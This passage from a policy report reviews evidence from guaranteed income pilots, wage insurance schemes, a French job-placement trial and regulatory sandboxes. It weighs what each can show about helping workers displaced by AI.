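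A national government can use other parts of the method without controlling officials' careers. It can let chosen places depart from its rules, pay them to take part, and add places in waves. It can also choose the sites itself. By Wang and Yang's test, sites were representative in 61% of the Chinese experiments where the central government assigned them, compared with 36% of those that accepted volunteers.

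The United States did something similar with welfare in the 1980s and 1990s. The federal government let states change the rules for cash aid to poor families if they agreed to evaluate the changes, usually with a randomised trial. These trials were much better tests than most of China's. Yet Congress replaced the cash aid programme in 1996, before many of the results were in.

State experiments are less informative about the most advanced AI models. In 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans. Those companies sell the same models in every state, so comparing California with Texas would not show the law's effect. States can learn more from one another about policies whose effects stay within their borders, such as rules for AI in schools or retraining for people who lose their jobs.

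## Guaranteed income pilots and what they can say about AI job loss

Governments and charities have piloted guaranteed income more often than any other policy meant for an economy with fewer jobs. Recipients get regular cash to spend as they like, without the conditions that Mexico attached to Progresa. Most pilots pay a selected group, usually people on low incomes, whereas a universal basic income would go to everyone.

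*What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026), a review from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, describes how automation entered the debate over basic income. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, suggested in 2016 that technology might displace so many workers that the United States would need a universal basic income, and that someone should first try it on a smaller scale. He then helped fund a large trial organized by OpenResearch, which The 19th (2024), an American news site, describes as a nonprofit lab he founded. The main results came out in July 2024, more than eight years after his proposal.

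### $1,000 a month in Texas and Illinois

From November 2020 to October 2023, a trial in and around Dallas and Chicago gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 randomly chosen participants and $50 a month to a control group of 2,000. Participants were between 21 and 40 at the start and had household incomes of at most three times the official poverty line. The average household income was about $29,900 a year, so the $1,000 payments raised it by about 40%.

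Researchers often lose touch with people during a trial this long. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) reports that 96% of participants answered a survey after 30 months. The $50 payments probably helped keep the control group involved. The team also used state employment records and asked participants to log their days in a phone app.

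Recipients worked less than the control group. The share with a job was 3.9 percentage points lower, and average working time fell by one to two hours a week. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much. Leaving out the payments themselves, recipients' own income was about $1,800 a year lower than the control group's, and their households' income was about $3,300 lower. Since recipients got $950 a month more than the control group, or $11,400 a year, each extra dollar reduced the household's other income by

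3,300 / 11,400 ≈ 29 cents

and left the household 71 cents better off. Incomes rose in both groups over the three years, so the typical recipient did not earn less than before the trial. Recipients' earnings simply grew more slowly.

The size of the fall in employment is uncertain. The estimate was 2.2 percentage points using surveys alone and 6.6 using state records alone, a difference partly due to the records missing most gig work. Vivalt and colleagues prefer the combined estimate of 3.9 points, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 7.2.

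There was little sign that the payments let people hold out for a better job, retrain or start a business, which many supporters of guaranteed income hope they will do. Recipients' jobs were no better than the control group's, and the researchers could rule out an average wage gain of more than 60 cents an hour. Recipients showed more interest in starting a business, but the number who did so hardly changed. Those in their twenties may have studied a little more, though this could be chance. Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure, and they spent no more time on childcare than the control group. Those who were out of work stayed out for an average of 8.6 months, compared with 7.8 in the control group.

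Recipients reported spending about $300 a month more than the control group, mostly on everyday goods and services such as food, transport and utilities. They also spent more on their health, education and children, and were more likely to move. The true increase was probably larger, because people forget purchases when they answer surveys and recipients had saved very little. They seem to have used nearly all the money to spend more or work less.

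Recipients were also happier and less stressed than the control group in the first year, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the second. If the trial had lasted only twelve months, as many American pilots do, its organisers could truthfully have reported that cash made people happier.

### Finland tests a different incentive

In a trial in 2017 and 2018, Finland's government chose 2,000 people at random from those on the lowest unemployment benefits and gave them €560 a month instead. This was roughly what they already received after tax, but they could keep all of it if they found a job, and they no longer had to look for work to qualify. About 173,000 others on the same benefits formed the control group. Mandatory participation avoided the bias of studying only people keen enough to volunteer.

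The trial greatly increased recipients' financial gain from taking a job. For a job at €2,000 a month, taxes and lost benefits would have taken about 66% of the wage from the average person in the control group, but only 43% from the average recipient (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen 2021, *Removing Welfare Traps*). Taking the job would have left a recipient about €1,150 a month better off, compared with €690 for someone in the control group.

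Even so, recipients worked only 1.5 days more in the first year than the control group, which averaged 49 days. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.3 days fewer to 5.4 days more, so there may have been no effect. In the second year recipients worked 6.6 days more, with an interval from 1.3 to 11.9, but by then the government had changed the rules for everyone else.

From January 2018, Finland's "activation model" required unemployed people to do at least 18 hours of paid work or five days of training every three months, or meet a small earnings target from self-employment. Anyone who fell short lost 4.65% of their benefit for the next three months. Social Europe's *Basic income* reports that the rule applied to about two-thirds of the control group and slightly under half of the recipients, some of whom still claimed other benefits. The second-year gain could therefore be due to the basic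 income, the new rule or both. The government introduced the rule everywhere at once, so nobody could measure its effect separately.

This confusion matters fairly little because the estimated effect is small either way. In *Activation model made evaluating the basic income experiment more complicated*, Hämäläinen and Verho (2020) estimate that basic income increased employment by between one and a half and six days a year, and point out that even six days would not make it a good way to raise employment. The experiment is still useful because it showed that people worked no less when officials stopped requiring them to look for a job.

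Recipients also reported better mental health and greater life satisfaction, according to the Finnish Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020). This evidence is much weaker. Jauhiainen, Kangas and colleagues report in *Evaluation of the experiment* that only 31% of recipients and 20% of selected control group members answered the survey. Nobody had surveyed either group before the payments began, and some of the control group may have been unhappy about the new benefit rule.

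### Why Finland stopped

In 2018 the Finnish government declined to extend the trial, and many newspapers reported that it had failed, although it had not yet produced any results. Global Government Forum's *Finland decides not to expand basic income trial* quotes Olli Kangas, who led the research, as saying that the trial was running to plan. He had wanted another €40 million to €70 million to pay a basic income to people with jobs, but the government refused, according to a report carried by MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site.

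De Wispelaere, Halmetoja and Pulkka (2018), in *The Rise (and Fall) of the Basic Income Experiment in Finland*, find it surprising that the trial happened at all. Only one of the three parties in the coalition supported basic income. The government mainly wanted to get unemployed people into work, and it was willing to try both a payment without conditions and stricter conditions. A two-year trial was also an easy way for the prime minister to show support for an idea that his coalition partners disliked.

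The Finnish government had planned to include people with jobs from the start. The tax authority said it could not change its systems in time, and ministers did not want a delay. Parliament passed the law less than three weeks before the first payments were due. To keep things simple, the government left the payments untaxed and did not raise other taxes to pay for them. De Wispelaere and colleagues cite an estimate that adopting the same model nationally would have left an €11 billion budget shortfall, so Finland could not have afforded to scale the version it tested, whatever the results.

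### More than 250 American pilots

The Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026) counts more than 250 guaranteed income pilots in 40 states and Washington, D.C., over the past decade. The group campaigns for cash support and funded some of the early pilots. Many cities started theirs during the pandemic with federal relief money.

Corinth and Mayhew, working from a different list, identified 122 pilots that started between 2017 and 2025. These paid $481 million to about 41,000 people. The average pilot lasted 18 months and paid $616 a month. Only 52 had published results for individuals, and only 30 were randomised trials that reported effects on employment.

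Across those 30 trials, guaranteed income raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points. In the four trials with at least 500 recipients, it lowered the share by an average of 3.2 points. Both averages weight every trial equally, so a trial with 100 recipients counts as much as the Los Angeles trial, which had 3,202. When trials are weighted by number of recipients, the average across all 30 is a fall of about 0.4 points.

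None of these averages means much, because so many of the trials were too small. Their results range from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20. Half had 151 recipients or fewer. With 151 people in each group and about half of them in work, only a gap of more than 11 points would be statistically significant. Trials also lost an average of 37% of their participants, which would raise the threshold to about 14 points. Dropout can also bias the results. If recipients who find a job are more willing to answer the final survey than those who don't, the payments will seem to have helped people find work.

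A large trial can have the same problem. The Los Angeles trial, one of the four largest, lost 55% of its participants. Another, in Chelsea, Massachusetts, paid people for only nine months and found no effect on employment. The OpenResearch trial paid people for longer than the other large trials and lost very few participants, so its result deserves more weight than any average across trials.

Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (October 2026) described some of the most recent American pilots, which gave people in the San Francisco Bay Area about $1,300 a month for a year. Google partly funded them. The programme interviewed Eli Tan, a New York Times reporter who had helped follow the recipients. One, a mother in Santa Cruz who was studying at a community college, was soon also supporting her own mother and sister, who moved in after a death in the family.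 Others took their children to an amusement park or ordered what they liked at a restaurant. Tan said that such things do not appear in economic data but made a huge difference to people's lives that year.

He is right that averages leave this out, but the interview gave no estimate of the pilots' effect on work or anything else.

### Ireland keeps its pilot

Ireland is unusual in having turned an income pilot into a lasting programme. From August 2022 until early 2026, the government paid €325 a week to 2,000 artists and other arts workers, chosen at random from about 8,000 eligible applicants. It followed a control group of about 1,000. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the payments generally let artists spend more time on their work and produce more of it. *Second tranche of successful Basic Income for the Arts applicants notified* (Tabachnikoff, 2026) reports that the scheme also improved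 artists' mental health.

In October 2025 the Irish government announced that it would make the scheme permanent. *Update on Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts* (Baker, 2026) notes that the final evaluation report has still not come out, though five earlier reports appeared during the pilot. The new scheme is no larger than the old one. It will pay 2,000 artists €325 a week for three years and then choose a different 2,000, so each artist's payments are temporary.

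The new scheme has started slowly. More than 10,000 people applied by May 2026, and by 4 December the government had selected only 1,247. It ruled an undisclosed number of applicants ineligible, and 166 of them appealed. Officials have rejected 150 of the appeals and will not choose the remaining artists until they have decided the other 16. The Irish Times' *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (2026) reports that unsuccessful applicants found the process "maddening" and lacking in transparency. The Green Party, which started the pilot while in government, called the handling of the new scheme "shambolic".

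*The Arts Council welcomes funding increase in Budget 2027* (Casey, 2026) reports that the government has set aside €34.4 million for a full year of payments. That covers the €33.8 million needed to pay 2,000 artists €325 a week. The difficulty is deciding who counts as a professional artist. A guaranteed income for people who lose their jobs to AI would probably face a harder version of this problem, because employers rarely have a single reason for a layoff. Officials could avoid it by paying everyone who loses a job, but this would cost more.

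Because the Irish government still chooses recipients for its scheme by lottery, it could keep comparing them with eligible applicants who were not selected. This would provide a new control group every three years at little extra cost, an advantage that most permanent programmes lack.

### What temporary payments leave out

A person who knows that the money will stop in three years has a good reason to keep a job. OpenResearch's recipients searched for work more actively in the final year, and the employment gap between them and the control group seemed to narrow as the payments ended. A permanent income might therefore reduce work more. It might also change decisions that take decades to pay off, such as whether to train for a new profession.

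Under a standard economic theory, a 30-year-old would spend only about 10% of a three-year windfall while it lasted and save the rest. OpenResearch's recipients used nearly all of their payments as they arrived. If people treat monthly cash as money for that month, they may respond to a permanent payment much as they did to a temporary one.

The trial also could not measure market-wide effects, because its 1,000 recipients were scattered across 19 counties. If all their neighbours had received the money too, employers might have had to raise pay for unpleasant jobs, and landlords might have charged more. Shops would have sold more and might have hired more people. Living without a job might also have become more acceptable. Jauhiainen and colleagues think Finland would have learned more about such effects by paying everyone in a few chosen regions.

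Alaska offers some evidence, because it has paid almost all its residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Corinth and Mayhew cite one study that found no effect on how much Alaskans work and another that found a moderate reduction. But the dividend was only $1,606 in 2019, and the state funds it from oil wealth. Paying about 270 million American adults $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, more than half of current federal revenue.

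Diego Daruich and Raquel Fernández, in *Universal Basic Income* (2024), used an economic model to simulate paying every American household a basic income at the poverty line, funded by higher taxes. The model follows families across generations and includes parents' decisions about how much to invest in their children's skills. In the simulation, most adults alive at the start would vote for the payment, but all later generations would prefer to live without it, because people would acquire fewer skills and taxes would have to rise further to make up for the lost income. They also tried to represent automation by making workers more likely to lose their jobs. They concluded that a basic income might help current workers through a transition but could still be a bad policy in the long run.

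A three-year trial is too short to detect an effect on the next generation, though a model can be used to estimate one if its assumptions hold. If AI shifted a large share of income from workers to the owners of chips and robots, a government could tax those owners instead of workers, as *AI 2040* proposes with its permits. Higher taxes would then discourage work and study less.

### Paying people when jobs are disappearing

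OpenResearch's recipients lived in an economy that was recovering from the pandemic and adding jobs. Most of those who stopped working could expect to find another job if they wanted one. Employment among recipients fell more in Texas, where jobs were growing faster, than in Illinois. Perhaps people leave a job more readily when they think they can replace it. If so, they would be less likely to quit as AI made work scarce. The researchers had not planned this comparison, though, and Texas also had lower living costs and less generous public benefits.

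The result would also matter less if AI had made jobs scarce. A person who stops working reduces what the economy produces when employers are short of staff, but mostly makes room for another applicant when ten people apply for every job. The main objection to guaranteed income would then be much weaker, though the program would cost more as more people came to depend on it.

People who lost jobs to AI would also differ from the people in the pilots. Participants in the OpenResearch trial had an average personal income of about $21,000 before it began, so $12,000 a year was a large increase. It would replace only about a sixth of the salary of an office worker who lost a $70,000 job to AI. That worker might also have a mortgage and a disappearing profession, and these trials do not show whether $1,000 a month would help such a person start again. Corinth and Mayhew doubt that results from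 any of the pilots would apply to an economy transformed by AI.

### Two readings of the same results

Gerena (2024), in *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted*, objects to the headline claim that cash makes people "less productive". He runs UpTogether, a nonprofit that manages guaranteed income programmes. He accepts that OpenResearch's recipients worked slightly fewer hours, but thinks journalists drew the wrong lesson from it. Vivalt and colleagues, who measured the fall, make the related point that recipients chose to give up some income for free time, which shows that they valued the time highly.

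The Economic Security Project argues that cash works best when people are going through a change such as a layoff or a new baby, and that broad averages hide this. In Philadelphia, families who received cash for rent were half as likely to become homeless as those who did not. Among young people leaving foster care in New York, homelessness fell from 13% to 1% within a year. The argument is plausible, but anyone who searches 250 pilots for good results will find some by chance. The New York figures also compare the same people before and after, and some of them would have found a home without the cash.

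*What 122 Universal Basic Income Experiments Actually Show*, an article in The Daily Economy, uses Corinth and Mayhew's figures to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that the larger trials confirm the economic prediction that people work less when they have other income. It predicts that AI will create new jobs as it destroys old ones, and recommends lower taxes, fewer licensing rules and welfare accounts with a work requirement. The article is right to give the larger trials more weight. But a fall of three or four percentage points in employment is moderate, and it can't be used to predict whether enough new jobs will appear.

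People disagree similarly about Finland's results. Lehto, writing for a European network of basic income campaigners, says that basic income did more for employment than the activation model. He cannot know this, because Finland never ran a randomised trial of the activation model. Critics who cite Finland as proof that basic income discourages work have even less evidence, since recipients worked at least as much as the control group in both years.

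Part of this disagreement is about values. A trial can measure how many hours people give up, but people will still differ on whether a parent's free afternoon is worth the lost wages and taxes. Another part is about the future of AI, which no cash pilot can settle. But a trial could test one point in dispute, whether cash helps people who have just lost a job find a good new one or only delays their return to work.

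### A trial that could tell them apart

Such a trial would recruit people who had just lost jobs in occupations where AI already does much of the work, such as translation. Everyone would get the usual unemployment benefits, and a lottery would decide who also received $1,000 a month. If the Economic Security Project is right, recipients might take longer to find a job but would be earning more after three years. If The Daily Economy is right, they would stay out of work longer without earning more afterward. OpenResearch couldn't test this because it did not choose people who were going through a layoff.

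The organisers could learn about permanent payments by promising some recipients one year of money and others five, and comparing the two groups during the first year, when both would receive the same amount. They could also look for market-wide effects by randomly assigning towns to three groups, and paying every eligible worker in the first group, half in the second and none in the third. If displaced workers without payments found jobs more easily in towns where half were paid than in towns where nobody was, recipients were probably leaving vacancies for them to fill.

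The charity GiveDirectly has used a similar design in rural Kenya, where it pays every adult in some villages and has promised some of those villages twelve years of payments. Labour markets there are too different for the results to be conclusive about American office workers, but the project shows that an organisation can run such a trial.

It would have to be large. As in the job-coaching example, a reliable test for a 3-point change in employment needs about 4,400 people in each group. Paying that many people $1,000 a month for three years would cost

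4,400 × $36,000 ≈ $158 million

before the costs of running the trial. This is a lot for one study, but the $481 million that went to recipients in the 122 American pilots would have covered it three times over.

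## Help for displaced workers: trials of wage insurance and job placement

Unlike a guaranteed income, wage insurance pays people only once they have taken a new job that pays less than the one they lost. Suppose a worker loses a job that paid $60,000 a year and takes another at $44,000. A scheme that covers half the loss would pay

0.5 × ($60,000 − $44,000) = $8,000 a year

usually for two years. During that time the worker would have $52,000 a year to live on.

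Economists expect such payments to get people back to work sooner, because low offers become more attractive and people have more reason to look for work and turn down fewer jobs. This matters because employers tend to offer lower wages to people who have been out of work for a long time. But the payments could also lead people to accept worse jobs than they would have found by searching longer. If the worker in the example could have found a job at $54,000 after a few more months, the payments would cut the immediate cost of settling for $44,000 from $10,000 a year to $5,000. Once the payments stopped, the worker would lose the full $10,000 a year. The government would also be paying many people to take jobs they would have taken anyway.

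Canada and the United States have both tried wage insurance. *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project* (Voyer, 2010) describes the rules of the Canadian trial, and *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) describes those of the American scheme.

| | Canadian trial, 1995–96 | US scheme from 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of lost pay covered | 75% | 50% |
| Maximum payment | C$250 a week | $10,000 in total |
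| Who could apply | People who had lost a job for good after at least three years of continuous work | People aged 50 or over who had lost a job because of foreign trade |
| Type of new job | At least 30 hours a week | Pay of no more than $50,000 a year |
| Deadline for finding it | 26 weeks | None |
| When payments ended | Two years after the offer | Two years after the new job began or unemployment benefits ran out, whichever came first |

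### Canada: a small gain at a high price

The Canadian trial enrolled 8,144 people in five places, including Toronto, Winnipeg and Saskatoon, and offered wage insurance to a randomly chosen half. The offer raised the share who found full-time work within six months by 4.4 percentage points. But fifteen months after random assignment, people offered the insurance were earning 4.6% less on average than the control group. Some had probably settled for lower-paid jobs.

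The government saved almost nothing on unemployment benefits. In the first 15 months it spent C$1,340 for each person who had the offer, but those people ended up only C$569 better off, because more than half of the money replaced wages they would otherwise have earned.

Only two in ten people offered wage insurance ever received a payment, mainly because six in ten had not found a job by the deadline. In group interviews, workers said the offer did not make them search harder or start sooner, but led them to consider lower-paid jobs and other fields. Voyer, whose organisation ran the trial, concluded that governments should not expect wage insurance to speed up the return to work by much. He thought it could still be a good way to compensate a well-chosen group for their losses.

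### The United States: large gains for workers over 50

The American scheme was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that mainly offered retraining and longer unemployment benefits. Wage insurance began as a pilot in 2002 with the same 26-week deadline as Canada's, and few people used it. Congress dropped the deadline when it made the scheme permanent in 2009, and many more people took part. Congress had no reliable estimate at the time of whether wage insurance worked. The official evaluation of the pilot did not come out until 2012, and the evaluators had serious doubts about their comparison group.

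Hyman and colleagues filled this gap by using the age limit. People who lose their jobs at 49 and at 50 are much alike, but only the older ones could get wage insurance straight away. If employment jumps at exactly 50, the scheme is a likely cause. But disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which leads some people to stop working. The researchers therefore also looked at workers whose claims the Labor Department had rejected because it did not blame trade for their employers' job cuts. These workers could not get wage insurance at any age, so a change in their employment at 50 would reflect the other rules.

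Two years after the layoffs, employment in the approved group was 8.8 percentage points higher just above the age limit than just below it. In the rejected group it was 7.7 points lower. The estimated effect of wage insurance is the difference:

8.8 − (−7.7) = 16.5 percentage points

Nearly half of this figure depends on the assumption that, without wage insurance, the approved workers would have had the same 7.7-point fall. A check at age 55 supports this assumption. The disability rules loosen again at that age but the wage insurance rules don't change, and employment in the approved group fell by a similar amount.

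Over the first two years, the offer of wage insurance raised employment by between 8 and 17 percentage points. The effect had disappeared after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned about $18,000 more in total than they would have without the scheme (roughly $69,000). They returned to work about three months sooner. Their starting pay was no lower on average, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a cut of 11%. Eligible workers were no more likely than others to change industry, although supporters had hoped wage insurance would help people move into growing industries.

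These effects are large for a payment that averaged about $5,600 per recipient and that most eligible people never received. By Hyman and colleagues' figures, only about half of eligible workers used any part of the trade programme, and at most a quarter of the 50-year-olds among them took wage insurance, which implies at most about one in eight of those eligible at that age. The share was probably higher in the layoffs they mainly studied, which they chose because take-up was likely to be high. The offer of wage insurance can also make people search harder, even if the job they find pays too much to qualify. But when the researchers put the scheme's rules into a standard model of job search, the model predicted a return to work only six or seven weeks sooner, about half the gain they had measured.

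The true effect may therefore be smaller than the headline figures, but the scheme probably still paid for itself. Hyman and colleagues estimate that higher tax receipts and lower unemployment benefits saved the government about $10,800 per eligible worker, while payments and administration cost about $3,100. Even half those savings would exceed the cost.

### Why the results differ

Canada's program covered more of the lost pay but produced smaller gains, so generosity cannot explain the difference in results. Hyman and colleagues suspect that Canada's 26-week deadline for finding a new job was responsible, since more than 30% of the eligible Americans who found new jobs took longer than that. The deadline is probably part of the explanation, but much of the American gain came from people who returned to work after a single quarter without a job, and many of them would have met Canada's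 deadline.

Age may also affect how well wage insurance works, because older workers have less time left to benefit from retraining or from holding out for a better job. The Canadian trial was not limited to older workers. Germany offered wage insurance to people over 50, but they had to apply before starting the new job, and so few did that researchers could not get a clear estimate of its effect.

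The comparison groups also differed. Canada's control group got ordinary unemployment benefits. The American comparison group, workers just under 50, could get extended benefits if they enrolled in training, so some of the employment gap in the first two years may have arisen because they were training instead of working. When Hyman and colleagues simulated the scheme with benefits that lasted only 26 weeks, its effect on time out of work shrank by less than 7%. This suggests that the length of benefits explains little of the effect, but the simulation leaves out the training itself.

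A government could settle much of this by randomly giving some displaced workers a 26-week deadline and others none.

### A scheme that closed before its results came out

The trade programme's legal authority expired at the end of June 2022, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Baseline Projections* (2026). People already receiving benefits could keep them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Firms* explains, but newly displaced groups could no longer join. The Department of Labor's *Federal Unemployment Benefits and Allowances* shows a request of $500,000 for wage insurance in 2026, half the amount it received in 2024. Hyman and colleagues published their study in May 2024, almost two years after the scheme closed to new workers.

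In March 2026 Linda Sánchez, a Democratic member of Congress, introduced the *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026), which would revive the trade programme and includes a section on wage insurance. PolicySoup's bill tracker, *H.R. 7805 (119th) Congressional Activities*, lists it as still in committee. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if this Congress does not pass it.

People have proposed a wider American scheme since the 1980s. President Obama called for one in 2016, and the Upjohn Institute's *President Obama Proposes Wage Insurance Program* describes the idea as social insurance for people who have permanently lost their jobs. Litan's *Wage insurance* (2016) presented it as a policy both parties could support. Hyman and colleagues say a lack of evidence on how a large American programme would work held such proposals back.

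That is only part of the explanation, because Congress has had favourable evidence since 2024 and has not acted on it. The scheme was also too small to have many defenders. Just over 30,000 people received payments between 2009 and 2021, and in one survey only 53% of workers covered by the trade programme knew that wage insurance existed. It was a minor part of that programme, so it ended when Congress let the programme lapse, regardless of its merits. The pilot had revealed a flaw in the rules, which Congress corrected, but nobody arranged a credible evaluation afterwards. The researchers eventually had to request government records under freedom of information law and match them to census data.

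### When helping one person costs another a job

Comparing workers aged 49 and 50 cannot show whether the older ones took jobs that would otherwise have gone to someone else. This probably mattered little in the American scheme, because fewer than 0.3% of people making new claims for unemployment benefits were eligible for it. It would matter more in a national scheme, as it would with job coaching.

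France ran a trial in 2007 and 2008 that could detect this problem. The government paid private agencies to help people under 30 who had at least a two-year degree and had generally been out of work for six months or more. Each person got a dedicated adviser and was supposed to meet them every week. An agency could earn up to €2,100 per person, but it received 40% of the fee only if the person found a job lasting at least six months, and another 35% only if they were still employed six months later.

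Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, used two lotteries. The first set the share of eligible jobseekers who would be offered help in each of 235 local job markets: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. The second chose which individuals in each area would get the offer. The researchers could then compare jobseekers who got no offer in areas where others did with similar jobseekers in areas where nobody did. An ordinary trial can't make this comparison, because everyone in its control group lives alongside people who are getting help.

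After eight months, jobseekers offered the programme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than the control group, who lived in the same areas but were not offered it. But the control group were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than jobseekers in areas with no programme, so most of the apparent gain came from the control group doing worse. By twelve months, even the advantage over the control group had gone.

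Only about a third of the people with the offer took it up, so the effect on each participant was larger. Crépon and colleagues estimate that for every 1,000 participants, 36 found stable jobs because of the programme. The same areas had about 2,300 eligible jobseekers who did not take part, and of these

2,300 × 0.021 ≈ 48

lost out on a stable job. The estimated result is a net loss of 12 jobs, though the true figure could well be zero or a small gain. An ordinary trial would have credited the programme with 57 jobs per 1,000 participants. Even then, each job would have cost about €10,000 and come on average only four months sooner.

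The evidence for displacement is not conclusive. The 2.1-point loss was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. The researchers found clear losses among men but not women, and could not explain why. They also could not show that the losses grew as the share of people offered help rose. This may be because eligible graduates made up only about 19% of young jobseekers, so even offering help to all of them left out most young jobseekers.

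### If AI displaces many workers at once

The French losses were concentrated where jobs were scarce. As the 2008 recession took hold, eligible jobseekers in high-unemployment regions who did not take part were 7.7 percentage points less likely to find a stable job. The researchers found no significant losses in other places and periods. Where jobs were scarce, employers had a limited number of vacancies to fill in the short run, and the advisers mostly changed who filled them.

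A government that tested job placement in good times could therefore get a valid result that would not apply in a sudden wave of AI layoffs, when it would most want to expand the programme. Anthropic's policy ideas are tiered by the severity of job losses, and the French trial supports treating placement help the same way. Placement help would be reasonable when AI eliminates some occupations while others are hiring. If most employers were cutting jobs, the money would probably do more good as income support or subsidies for new jobs.

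Wage insurance could run into the same problem. If an insured worker takes a job that somebody else would have got, the government saves one person's unemployment benefits and pays another's. Hyman and colleagues' figures imply that the American scheme would still pay for itself unless displacement wiped out about 70% of the savings. Encouragingly, they found no significant difference in its effects between counties with high and low unemployment. But the French estimates suggest that the loss could be that large in a weak job market. In a national scheme, employers might also offer lower wages, knowing that the government would make up half the difference.

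A more basic limit is that wage insurance pays nothing to people who cannot find a job. It suits a transition in which AI pushes people into worse-paid work, but would do little if AI left them without work.

The American rules would also exclude many of the people AI might affect first. A financial analyst whose pay fell from $110,000 a year to $65,000 would have got nothing, because the new job paid more than the $50,000 limit. Officials would also have to establish why each person was laid off, as they would with a guaranteed income for displaced workers. The trade programme's investigators could demand company records, but they still needed a good deal of discretion to separate the effects of trade from those of automation.

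### The proposals of 2026

In 2026, several American groups proposed help for workers displaced by AI. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) includes wage insurance among its near-term policies. It relies on the American study but understates the rise in employment, reporting it as 8% to 17% when the study gives percentage points. It also counts Germany's *Kurzarbeit* as wage insurance, although that scheme subsidises shorter hours so that people can keep their jobs. The roadmap says that wage insurance largely pays for itself but doesn't mention that the estimate comes from a very small programme.

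AI Frontiers recommends that governments expand policies such as wage insurance, and does not call for a trial of wage insurance first. The only experiment it discusses is with universal basic capital, which would give everyone an ownership stake in companies. It cites economists who want to start experimenting now because spreading ownership widely would take decades.

Third Way, a centrist think tank, would start with education. Its *AI Disruption Plan* calls skills the most powerful defence against technological disruption, and The Hill reports that the plan also proposes better unemployment insurance and a federal wage insurance scheme. Brookings complains that election platforms often offer only broad sketches, when governing requires detailed proposals. Robert Litan has since published a detailed proposal with costs, *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*,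 ten years after he made the case for wage insurance.

Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the pace of AI job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers today. This is a fair objection to waiting for perfect evidence, since people who lose their jobs during a long trial need help before it ends. A government could still gather evidence by passing a national wage insurance law and phasing it in across areas in random order, as Mexico did with Progresa. Researchers could then see whether uninsured jobseekers did worse in areas where the program had started than in areas still waiting for it.

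Such a test would have to be large, because the French trial, with 235 areas, could only just detect a 2-point loss. But it could produce results faster than the French trial, which took five years from when the first people joined. Privacy rules had forced the French researchers to rely on surveys instead of tax or social security records. American employers already report each worker's earnings to their state every quarter. If the law gave evaluators access to those records from the start, they could see within about a year of the first layoffs whether insured workers were returning to work sooner and whether others were losing out.

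## Regulatory sandboxes: trying out rules for AI

Governments can pilot rules as well as payments. In a regulatory sandbox, firms test a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules waived. Financial regulators made the idea popular, and several governments now run or plan sandboxes for AI.

In some sandboxes, the regulator only advises a firm on how existing rules apply to a new product, and the firm still has to follow all of them. In others, the regulator agrees not to enforce a particular rule against one firm for a limited time. Advice can help a firm obey a rule, but a government that wants to know whether it still needs the rule has to let somebody operate without it.

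### From application to exit

Utah waives state rules for some AI products. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the state legislature created in 2024, asks a company what its product does, who would use it and which state rule prevents its use. The office's *Regulatory Relief Process* then requires a working demonstration that staff can try to break, along with the company's privacy and insurance policies. If the product is medical, outside clinicians and a working group from the state medical board also review the plan.

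The company and the office next negotiate an agreement. State law, which FindLaw reproduces, requires the agreement to limit the number and type of users, list the safeguards, and list the rules that the state will relax. The agency that normally enforces those rules must also sign it.

During the pilot, the company reports to the office every month, and the office can end the test at any time. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the maximum length as twelve months, with up to two twelve-month extensions. When the pilot ends, the old rule applies to the company again. Only the legislature or the responsible agency can change the rule for everyone, and the office hopes they will use the pilot's results to decide whether to do so.

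### The British scheme of 2016

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates Britain's financial firms, opened its sandbox to applicants in June 2016. It accepted 50 of 146 applicants in the first year, according to *FCA regulatory sandbox lessons learned from the first year in operation*, a summary by the law firm CMS. A start-up without a licence could get a restricted one for the test and apply for a full one afterwards. Ninety percent of the firms that finished testing in the first round were moving towards a wider launch. The FCA has since accepted more than 200 companies from over 630 applications, according to the ScaleUp Institute's *FCA Regulatory Sandbox*.

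Researchers have mostly asked whether the scheme helped the firms. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024) uses the fact that firms entered in waves to estimate the effect. It estimates that entering the sandbox increased the capital a firm raised by 15% and its chance of raising any by 50%, so a firm with a 20% chance would have had a 30% chance. Firms in the sandbox were also more likely to survive and took out more patents. The likely reasons are that investors knew more about these firms and that the firms had lower regulatory costs. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*, the FCA's supervision of the tests also reassured investors.

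A cruder comparison, between sandbox firms and new businesses in general, often makes the scheme look better than it should. eMarketer's *More than one fifth of fintechs in the UK regulators sandbox* compares the 22% of sandbox firms that had closed with the 60% of new British businesses that fail within three years. But the FCA had rejected about two-thirds of its first applicants, so the firms it accepted were probably already stronger than most.

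Even the better study does not show whether customers got safer or cheaper financial services, or whether Britain should have changed any of its rules. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), who also set out to measure effects on the wider industry, observe that entrepreneurs and investors talk about the sandbox as "a ticket to more investment opportunities". A sandbox could be very good at helping firms attract investment even if the regulator learned little from it.

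Five questions are worth asking about any AI sandbox: what the government is learning, what it compares the results with, who publishes them, who bears the harm if a test goes wrong, and whether the results have changed any law.

### Europe's late start

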